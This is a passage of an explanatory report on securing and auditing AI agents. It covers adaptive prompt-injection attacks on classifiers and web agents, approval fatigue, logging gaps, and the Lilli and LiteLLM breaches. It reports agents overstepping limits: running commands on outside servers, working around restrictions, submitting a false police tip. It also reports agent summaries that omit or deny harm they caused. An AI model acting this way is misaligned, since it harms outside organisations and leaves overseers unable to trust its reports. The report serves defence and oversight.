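| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 2 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 0.5 |

Spending two minutes reviewing each alert in the first row would take more than 33 hours a day, or four full-time staff. Blocking every flagged message automatically avoids that work but turns away 1,000 honest customers. A company will be tempted to raise the threshold, which would give results similar to the second row, with a tenth of the false alarms but four times as many missed attacks. The third row would be much better, but a company can't reach it by changing the threshold and would need a better classifier.

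The classifier works better where attacks are more common or fewer messages reach it. Running it only on requests that would change a record, for example, might cut the number it checks from 100,000 to 2,000. If all 10 attacks were among those 2,000, about a third of the alerts would be real.

The 95% figure also applies to a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten got past the classifier would be $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$, and with 14 attempts it would be just over 50%. The attacker would still need the model to follow the instructions in the message that got through.

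Real attempts are not independent. Resending a blocked message gains an attacker little, because the classifier will probably block it again, but an attacker who learns from each refusal does much better than the formula suggests. Deep and colleagues' attacker noticed that one phrase always triggered a block and a near-synonym did not, and then built later messages around the synonym. In every campaign that succeeded, almost nothing leaked for a long period, then disclosure jumped to nearly full in a single round. After that, the attacker can reuse the message that worked.

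Attackers also learn from other targets. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of their competition's 41 scenarios and against several model families. The 95% detection rate doesn't protect against an attacker who has tested messages on a rented copy of the tool and sends only one that went undetected.

### What adaptive attackers do to published defences

Researchers usually test a new defence against a fixed set of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though most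 of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two of the defences relied on wording alone, one by marking the trusted text with special symbols and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Classifiers did not do much better. Adaptive attacks beat three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, over 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office policy, such as a rule that rescheduling a meeting means deleting a tracking file. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag many real policies.

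Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker plenty of computing power and let it see the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Few people attacking a travel agency would have either advantage. But the researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who had less information. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

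*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. On one small model, the average worst-case attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. PIGuard and two other defences that Nasr and colleagues had tested were among the best against fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks beat these three up to 50% of the time, well below the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The two studies used different models and attacks, so a defence has no single success rate that a buyer could look up, and its results depend heavily on how hard the attacker works.

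The highest recent attack success rates come from tests of agents that use websites. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on mock versions of ten sites with a pop-up on top. The pop-up looked ordinary, such as a session-expiry notice, but its button led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a file download. The attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. Across 21 combinations of defence and agent type, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Attacks that had worked on one agent also worked on others without changes.

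The defences' limited input partly explains that result. The button's destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that inspected only the screenshot could not tell a fake sign-in notice from a real one. A person looking at the same pop-up might well have clicked too. Low-code makers therefore have reason to check what data a guardrail inspects before considering how accurate it is.

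Vendors' newest results look much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a system for the company's coding agent, with checks that scan tool results for hidden instructions and a classifier that reviews each action. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. However, the firm had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the new system. Because the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, the rule of thumb of $3/n$ should use the 72 scenarios, which means the true success rate could be as high as about 4%, even for attacks of the same kind. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, also contributed to Anthropic's article, so the company is aware of what an adaptive test might find.

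None of these studies attacked a low-code tool's complete set of guardrails. The nearest evidence is ShareLeak, a flaw in Copilot Studio that Capsule Security reported to Microsoft in November 2025. An attacker could put instructions into a SharePoint form that an agent would later read. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, but Claw Times, citing a VentureBeat report, says the patch did not fully prevent data theft. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* reports that in independent research, the platform's filters detected data theft but did not block it. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classes ShareLeak and a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce as incidents in which somebody took data, but the researchers themselves seem to have taken it.

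Classifiers are still worth using for the same reason as instructions. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most attackers may well be unsophisticated, though nobody has published a good count for low-code agents.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

A filter lowers the chance that an attack works, but a determined attacker can raise that chance again. Other controls, such as a fixed email recipient, limit what a successful attack can do, regardless of the message's content.

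Low-code tools offer such limits, but not always by default. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* describes two ways to fill in a tool's inputs. By default, the model chooses each value while it runs. The maker can instead enter a fixed value, such as one email address, which the model cannot change. Makers often don't need the model to choose, and changing the setting takes a few seconds.

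Each limit stops only certain kinds of harm. If Tenable's travel agent had been able to read bookings but not edit them, nobody could have changed the price to zero. The agent would still have revealed other customers' card details, because that required only read access. To prevent that, the booking system would have to check who the customer is and release only that customer's records. Removing the card numbers, which the agent had no obvious need for, from the list would also have worked. Tenable recommends splitting up data stores in this way and restricting edits to particular fields.

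Deep and colleagues argue for fixed rules, citing their output filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the model's secret instructions. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, and they conclude that application code, not the model, should enforce security. The conclusion is sound, but the result is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the scoring program searched for much the same text. The program counted a leak when a reply contained a secret, the agent's name or a run of words from the instructions. A reply that spelled a password backwards would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Because an attacker may be able to get the model to write a secret in a form the filter doesn't recognise, it is safer to restrict where data can go than to check what it looks like.

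Their results also support layered defences more than Deep and colleagues suggest. When they removed the output filter from their full set of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst of these scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counted for 0.30, so the remaining layers, each of which had failed alone, together protected every secret in that run. Deep and most of the other authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such safeguards.

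Fixed limits make agents less useful, and they can't settle every question. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to delete all temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which a simple rule can't capture. Limits also tend to loosen over time, because people click "always allow" and seldom tighten them later. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. They trace it to a configuration that let the agent change live systems during development work.

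### The dispute over human approval

When rules don't settle whether to allow an action, a tool can ask a person. Wang and colleagues argue that agent security requires this, mainly because only the user knows what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what a judge of the agent's actions would need to know, and a better model can't recover information that nobody supplied. The same injected text can also fool both an agent and a model that judges its actions. Of the 21 agent systems they examined that were in use in April 2026, many of them coding agents, 15 asked for approval while running.

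Human approval is most useful for actions that cannot be undone. A payment or an email to a customer is not sent until someone approves it, even if the model has gone badly wrong. According to Claw Times, Salesforce turned on human confirmation by default for actions involving email after researchers disclosed the Agentforce flaw. n8n's *AI Agent Governance* (2026) recommends approval for irreversible changes, messages to outsiders and anything that touches regulated data.

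People stop reading permission requests when they see too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone proves little because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

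In Anthropic's counts, human review added little to the classifier. People caught 6 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Approvals in an office may go better than they did in the experiment. The testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so mistakes had no consequences for them. A supervisor at a travel company can also judge "refund $4,000 to this account" more easily than most people can judge a line of code. Data from real use is consistent with the experiment, though less decisive, and it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when it runs without interruption. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a severe harmful action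 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, perhaps partly based on the kind of work they were doing.

The same study contains the best evidence that people can review well. When Claude Code presented a whole plan instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans. Many users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach, not because it was dangerous, but they had evidently read it. A plan comes up once per task and describes something the user cares about, while permission requests can come up dozens of times an hour.

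The two sides disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. Wang and colleagues want automated checks to handle clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions, so that people review only the uncertain ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For a low-code agent, that would mean requiring human approval for two or three tools at most. The travel agent could change dates without approval but send any request to change a price to a member of staff.

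The person approving a tool call needs to see the call itself. Thousands of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition left no trace in the agent's final reply, so an agent's summary is a poor basis for a decision. In n8n, the maker can set the approval request to show the tool's name and the exact values the model chose. Microsoft's *RM570434* (2026) still listed a similar approval switch for individual tools in Copilot Studio as in development in September. The Copilot Studio request will describe what the agent intends to do. If the model writes that description, an attacker who controls the model may be able to influence it.

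When an agent runs without a user, its maker has to name someone to receive approval requests, and the work waits until that person answers. If requests come in at night, or the person has left the company, a colleague will eventually want to turn off the approval step.

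## Why homegrown agents leave gaps in the record

Low-code platforms include sign-in, approval requests and logging, even if the person building the agent never switches them on. A team that writes its own agent has to build these features itself. It may build better versions than a platform offers, or it may leave them until after launch. If something goes wrong before they are in place, the team may never find out who asked the agent to act or why it did what it did.

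### What a team has to build

The loop that calls the model and runs its tools takes little code. Six other parts make the agent safe to run and possible to investigate.

| Part | What it does | Shortcut that works in a demo |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Gives the agent its own account and shows whose request it is carrying out | One shared account, or the developer's own |
| Tool permissions | Limit each tool to certain records and actions | A general login to the whole database |
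| Isolation | Keeps the agent's commands away from other systems | Running the agent on a machine inside the company network |
| Secret storage | Releases a key only when a tool needs it | Keys in environment variables, where any command can read them |
| Logging | Keeps a trace of each run | Messages on the developer's screen |
| Off switch | Stops current runs and cancels the agent's credentials | Closing the program |

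Cloud companies now sell some of these parts. *The Internal Blast Radius*, a report by the agent-security company Straiker, lists platforms for in-house agents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Snowflake and Databricks. The team still has to decide what each tool may do and who will read the logs.

The shortcuts are reasonable in a prototype, which has one user, invented data and a developer watching. They survive into production because the agent seems to work just as well with them. Somebody soon fixes a missing order-lookup tool because the demo fails without it, but the demo still works if the developer forgets to record who asked for each refund. With two weeks left before launch, a team will finish what users can see, leave the rest for the next version, and connect the prototype's general login to the real database.

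Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes the same problem with coding agents. These agents need to run commands to do their job, but teams often deploy them without limiting their access to the machine's credentials and network. Goel, who works at Microsoft, built a simple agent on GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in each of four risky scenarios. With secrets in environment variables and no safeguards, the agent did something unsafe in all ten runs. In another scenario, it used a general command tool in four of the ten runs for work that needed only a tool for reading and writing files.

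With only ten runs, a result of 4 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The result for secrets is firmer, since 10 out of 10 implies a true rate of at least 69% in that setup. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these risks.

### What an investigator cannot find out

Suppose a company's homegrown support agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues credits. One day it credits $9,000 to the wrong account.

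The finance system's log shows that an account named "support-agent" issued the credit at 14:07. This is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and every run of the agent uses it. The log therefore can't show who asked for the credit. The agent's own log may list a user for each run, but an investigator then has to match the two logs by time. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of runs in progress is

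$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which runs start and $W$ is how long they last on average. If ten runs start each minute and last four minutes, about 40 are in progress at 14:07, and any of them could have issued the credit.

A shared account also gives people access they shouldn't have, much as maker credentials do in a low-code tool. Goel suggests an on-behalf-of token, which carries the user's identity and permissions to the other system. The finance system could then record the employee's name in its log and refuse any request the employee had no right to make. But the team has to build and maintain a system for managing these tokens, which is a lot of work for three developers with a deadline.

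Even if the investigator finds the right run, the log may list only the tool, the account number and the amount. An employee could have typed the wrong number, a customer's email could have contained a hidden instruction, or the model could have confused two customers. All three would leave the same log entry. Without the text the model read, the investigator can't tell whether to look for an attacker or correct a mistake.

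Some teams leave the text out for good reasons. It takes up space, contains personal data, and sometimes includes passwords. A complete record of what employees ask an agent is also valuable to attackers, so it needs tighter access controls than an ordinary log.

Larger agents divide their work among sub-agents. One might read an email, another look up the order and a third issue the credit. If each keeps a log under its own run number, every log shows a reasonable step. The third sub-agent received an account number and credited it, as it was supposed to. But an investigator can't tell which email started the chain or what else that email set off. A developer can prevent this by creating one identifier for the original request and passing it to every sub-agent. This is easy to do at the start, but adding the identifier later won't link the old logs.

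An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its log can often edit or delete the log. Even without an attacker, an agent told to free up disk space might remove old logs. An investigator then can't tell whether the record is complete, and has reason to doubt even the entries that nobody touched. Sending each entry straight to a separate system, where the agent can add records but not change them, largely solves this.

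A team can get all of this right and still learn about the $9,000 credit from an angry customer, because nobody was reading the log. Although the log fully documents that credit, the company doesn't know whether the agent is making the same mistake with other customers until somebody reads it.

### The Lilli breach

Lilli is an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff and launched in 2023. It answers questions, analyses files and searches more than 100,000 internal documents, so it acts less independently than an agent that issues credits. On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall set its own AI agent to attack Lilli. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database. The Stack puts the cost of the attack at $20 in model usage.

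Lilli's technical documentation was public. It listed more than 200 endpoints, the web addresses through which programs communicate with Lilli, and 22 of them didn't require sign-in. One of these saved users' searches to the database and was open to SQL injection. Lilli's developers had used the standard defence for the values in each request but not for the field names. If a request set a field called "topic" to "airlines", "airlines" was harmless, but the database could treat "topic" as part of a command. CodeWall's agent put commands in the field names and learned a little more from each error message. After fifteen attempts, it started to receive real data.

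CodeWall says it could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability on 11 March and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. The Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to McKinsey saying the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk".

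McKinsey's statement confirms the flaw but none of CodeWall's figures. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and its founder told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact attack, so outsiders can't check the number of records or every step.

The strength of McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" depends on the logs behind it. Complete database logs for the two years that Lilli had been in use would make the finding strong, but logs covering only a few weeks could miss an earlier intruder. McKinsey's statement doesn't specify what records its investigators had.

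Most of what went wrong could have happened to any web application.

| Weakness in Lilli | Type | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public technical documentation | Ordinary web flaw | Finding the open endpoints |
| 22 endpoints without sign-in | Ordinary web flaw | Sending requests as a stranger |
| SQL injection through field names | Ordinary web flaw | Reading and changing the database |
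| No check on who owned a record | Ordinary web flaw | Reading individual employees' search histories |
| Lilli's instructions stored in the same database | Specific to AI systems | Changing how Lilli answered everyone |

The last row made the breach more serious than an ordinary database theft. CodeWall says an intruder could have rewritten Lilli's instructions with a single database command. Lilli might then have given consultants subtly wrong financial advice or ignored its rules on confidential material. CodeWall reports no such change and says it limited its testing to confirming the flaws. No prompt injection took place, so a classifier that screened employees' messages would not have stopped the attack.

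CodeWall also says that a changed instruction "leaves no log trail". This isn't always true, because a database can record every change, and a team can keep its instructions in version control with its code. A team that does neither couldn't tell what instructions its agent was following on a given day. The traces might contain every question and answer and still not explain why the answers changed.

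### The LiteLLM compromise

Teams that write their own agents still use other people's code. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call models from many companies in the same way. Developers usually download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the attacker probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases. The malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables, then sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. According to Trend Micro, people noticed because a bug in the malware crashed their machines. Malware without such a bug might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

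LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The download figures support the longer time. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions, and it estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The bad versions would make up 46% of that larger total. PyPI accordingly estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were "unpinned", meaning that the developer had not specified a version and automatically got the newest one.

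Some affected teams had never chosen to install LiteLLM. An agent framework or MCP server could have installed it as a dependency. After the attack, each team needed to know whether any of its machines had installed a compromised version and which secrets were on those machines. LiteLLM published scripts that searched a company's build logs for the two compromised versions. A team without such logs might have had to replace all its keys to be safe.

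A lock file would have helped with both prevention and investigation. It lists the exact version of every library in a program, with a digital fingerprint for each, so the program doesn't silently pick up a new release. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it fixed its component versions in advance. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that blocks any release less than, for example, three days old. This attack ended well within that time. Urgent security fixes need an exception, or the cooldown will delay them too.

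Nothing in the malware was specific to agents, and the same method works against any popular library. But a server that runs agents is a good target because, like a Langflow server, it holds keys. A company that writes its own agent avoids relying on a vendor's token store, but it can still share other points of failure with many companies, such as a popular library.

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

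The best evidence on unread records comes from the AI laboratories, which write their own agents and keep very detailed traces.

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip included the sentence "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police from other work.

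Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action. In different cases, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

OpenAI's case was more serious. An internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the server, and it read parts of the program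 files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

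Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time from detection to telling those affected |
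|---|---|---|
| False police tip | More than two months | Less than three weeks |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| January security test | At least six months | Less than six weeks |

Detection was the main problem at Anthropic. OpenAI was also slow to detect the breach, but it then knew about it for at least four weeks before telling Services Australia. Reading traces sooner would have shortened only the delay in detection. OpenAI chose to wait before telling the agency because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

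Waiting for a full account left a known flaw unfixed, although waiting can prevent false alarms. Services Australia could not start fixing the portal until it heard about the flaw, and its staff confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was still there. A two-line warning in August would have been more useful than a complete report in September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister also said OpenAI had taken too long. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

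### Why laboratories are untypical

Few companies run agents the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. Both test unreleased models, sometimes deliberately without safeguards, and ask some of them to break into computers. A support agent that issues credits has a much narrower job, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary homegrown agent will misbehave.

The laboratories also have far more to read. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. A company whose agent runs 500 times a day has few enough traces for people to read, but it probably has nobody assigned to read them.

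The problem was incomplete search as well as volume. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, but it had used an AI search to find the relevant ones, and that search missed a set. Anthropic came across the missing set while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. An ordinary company could easily make the same mistake if its teams keep agent logs in different places.

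Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since added, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access during the run. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Few in-house teams could build an equally good classifier, but many could write a simple rule that alerts someone when an agent contacts an unfamiliar address.

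The laboratories had kept their agents' traces, so they could work out months later what the agents had done. OpenAI, for example, could tell Services Australia that its agent had created a test file and read it back. A company that had logged only the names of the tools its agent used could not have given that answer.

### What teams gain by building their own

A team that writes its own tools can make them very narrow. The support agent's credit tool could be limited to $100 and pay only the customer whose email started the run. An injected instruction then couldn't make it credit $9,000 to a stranger. Straiker warns that teams often connect every tool they think the agent might need instead. Straiker sells protection against the resulting risks, but the temptation is real because people complain when a tool is missing, not when it is unnecessary.

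In-house developers can also read all the code and keep whatever traces they like, while vendors' customers often can't do either. Control over the code makes repairs faster. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and by the next day McKinsey had closed every endpoint that lacked sign-in. Microsoft's customers waited more than eight months for the CoSnitch patch. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because requiring sign-in is probably an easier repair.

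A homegrown agent's data also doesn't sit on a vendor's platform alongside other customers' data. The Lilli flaw exposed one firm, while the theft at Drift potentially affected more than 700 organisations. But the separation is rarely complete, since most teams still depend on a bought model. CodeWall says it found 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages passing between Lilli and outside AI services.

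### How teams check their agents

Pan and colleagues' study of agents in production drew on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners. It found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on people to evaluate them, and that 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Short runs are easier to follow, and someone who knows the work can spot a bad answer that an automatic test would miss. But a person who reads only the answer won't notice that the agent also opened a file it didn't need.

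Some teams hire outsiders to attack an agent before launch. Straiker describes one such test for Emergent, which makes an AI app builder. Emergent's personal agent, Wingman, connects to more than 18 other services. Straiker says Wingman's defences held, and that Emergent treats the model's output as a proposal that a separate layer of controls must approve. This is a sensible design, but Emergent brought Straiker in to do the test, and Straiker's account doesn't say how many attacks it tried.

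Ordinary security testing is still necessary, but it can miss flaws too. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners had found no problems in more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used security scanner, also missed the SQL injection flaw. Employees checking Lilli's answers would have had no reason to suspect the flaw, because it didn't affect the answers unless somebody used it to change Lilli's instructions.

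## How continuous auditing of agents in production works

Continuous production auditing is the ongoing review of agents' traces after launch. An organisation lists its agents, records what they do, protects the records, picks runs to review, judges them, responds to any harm and turns its findings into new tests. Experts recommend this most often for homegrown agents, whose developers can record whatever they like. It also works for bought and low-code agents if the vendor or platform provides full traces.

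### Finding the agents

Auditing agents requires a list of them, because nobody can audit an agent they don't know about. The list should give each agent's owner, purpose, tools, accounts and off switch. The consulting firm PwC's guide *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) advises companies to include agents that staff built in low-code tools, because the IT department may not know they exist. The list should also include the agents' connections. Microsoft warns that MCP connections are easy to create and can multiply without proper access controls or oversight.

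Auditors look for each kind of agent in a different place. Low-code platforms usually have an inventory of their agents. Third-party agents tend to appear among the outside applications that hold access tokens for a company's mail and files. Vercel might have noticed Context.ai there. Homegrown agents use service accounts and add to the company's bill from a model provider. If that bill is much larger than the known agents would produce, someone may be running another one.

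Some agents run on employees' own computers. Riley (2026) reports in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that Microsoft's discovery tools recognise 60 types of these agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* that Microsoft is also giving such agents identities separate from those of their users. A log can then show whether an employee or the employee's agent deleted a file.

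### What a trace should contain

Suppose a food wholesaler has an agent that reads customers' emails and updates their delivery addresses. Northgate Café writes to say it has moved. The agent searches for "Northgate", finds two customers and changes the address of the wrong one, Northgate Care Home. A useful trace of this run would have at least the following fields.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
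| Identifiers for the run and the original request | Run 7F3A, request R-20418 |
| Time of each step | 3 November, 14:02:11 to 14:02:38 |
| Versions of the agent, its instructions, its model and its tools | Delivery agent 2.1, instructions 12, the exact model name, address tool 4 |
| Who asked, and whose permissions the agent used | Email from customer 5521; the agent's own account |
| What the model read | The café's email and two customer records |
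| Each tool call, with its exact inputs | Change address of customer 5512 to 8 Mill Lane |
| The result, and the old value if something changed | Success; old address 41 Dock Road |
| Checks and approvals | Input classifier passed; nobody had to approve |

The customer numbers don't match, which reveals the mistake. The agent's closing message, "I have updated Northgate Café's address", gave no sign of it. The model read a harmless email and two similar names, so the investigator can rule out a hidden instruction and look at how the agent chooses between search results. Staff can restore the old address before the care home misses a delivery.

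Version numbers help because an agent's tools can change after somebody approves them. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a case in which an MCP tool's description changed after approval. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which software checked at each call. A trace that includes the fingerprint lets an auditor find every run that used the altered tool.

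### Protecting the records

A separate store that the agent cannot edit protects the traces from the agent, but an intruder in the store could still alter them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint. For each new entry $x_i$, the store computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the previous fingerprint to the new entry. If somebody changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute the chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another system.

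The chain cannot reveal runs that the agent's software never recorded. An auditor can look for these by comparing the traces with an independent count. If the customer database shows 900 address changes in a week and the traces account for only 870, something made the other 30 changes without recording a trace.

The traces also need protection from readers. Software should remove passwords and keys before saving an entry, and the store should record who opens each trace.

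### Choosing which runs to read

Consider an agent with 50,000 runs a day that causes harm in 1 of every 10,000, or about five times a day. Reviewers read a random 1% of the runs, which is 500 a day. The chance that a given run is harmful and also lands in the sample is one in a million. The chance that the reviewers open at least one harmful run within 14 days is therefore

$$1-(1-0.0001\times 0.01)^{50{,}000\times 14} \approx 50\%.$$

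By then the agent will have caused harm about 70 times. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 60 days, during which it causes harm about 300 times.

A reviewer may also fail to recognise a harmful trace. The wholesaler's trace shows a polite email and a successful update, and a tired reviewer could easily miss that two digits of the customer number are swapped. If reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful traces they open, the chance of finding a case within 14 days falls from 50% to 34%.

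It is more efficient to concentrate on runs that could do lasting damage, which software can identify from the tool calls. Suppose that 2,000 of the 50,000 daily runs send data out or change a record, and that these include four of the five harmful ones. (The split is illustrative.)

| Runs that reviewers read | Number a day | Harmful runs included per day | Chance of including one within a day | Chance within 14 days |
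|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of all runs | 500 | 0.05 | 5% | 50% |
| Random quarter of runs that send data out or change a record | 500 | 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Every run that sends data out or changes a record | 2,000 | 4 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Both samples contain 500 traces a day, but the targeted one includes 20 times as many harmful runs as the random one. Reading all 2,000 traces would find four times as many as the targeted sample, but at two minutes each it would take 67 hours a day, so most companies would need software to do the first pass.

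Targeting misses the fifth harmful run each day because that run neither sends nor changes anything. It might show an employee a colleague's salary, for example. A company should therefore also review a small random sample of runs, as well as any run that leads to a complaint.

### Judging a run

The reviewer has to compare the agent's actions with the requests that people made and were authorized to make. The agent's own summary is poor evidence of what it did. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

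The researchers instead used ordinary code to inspect the files, database rows and sent mail after each session. Companies can do the same for many tasks. For example, the wholesaler could write a rule that flags any address change for a customer other than the sender of the email. Such a rule takes so little compute that it can run on every trace, but it finds only the mistakes somebody has anticipated.

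AI reviewers can look for less predictable problems, but they also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues used a language model and automatic checks to review 26 of the test environments they had built. The reviews rejected all 8 faulty environments but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. These rates don't carry over to production traces, because the model was judging test designs, but they show that a reviewer can catch every fault by rejecting a lot of good work too. When harm is rare, most alarms will be false even at a much lower error rate.

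An AI reviewer also reads whatever the agent read, including any hidden instructions. It should have no tools, and its approval shouldn't override a fixed rule that has flagged the run.

A company can test its reviewers, human or AI, by planting traces that contain known harm among the real ones. If the reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted traces, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%.

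Microsoft thinks auditors will need to know why an agent acted as well as what it did. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*, reports that the company wants more access to models' reasoning. This access would help most when an agent knowingly works around a rule, and may help less with ordinary accidents. Wang and colleagues had a model read transcripts of 164 harmful sessions, and in none of them had the agent named the hazard before acting. In 64 sessions, the hazard was visible in something the agent had already read.

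### Delayed review, live alerts and automatic suspension

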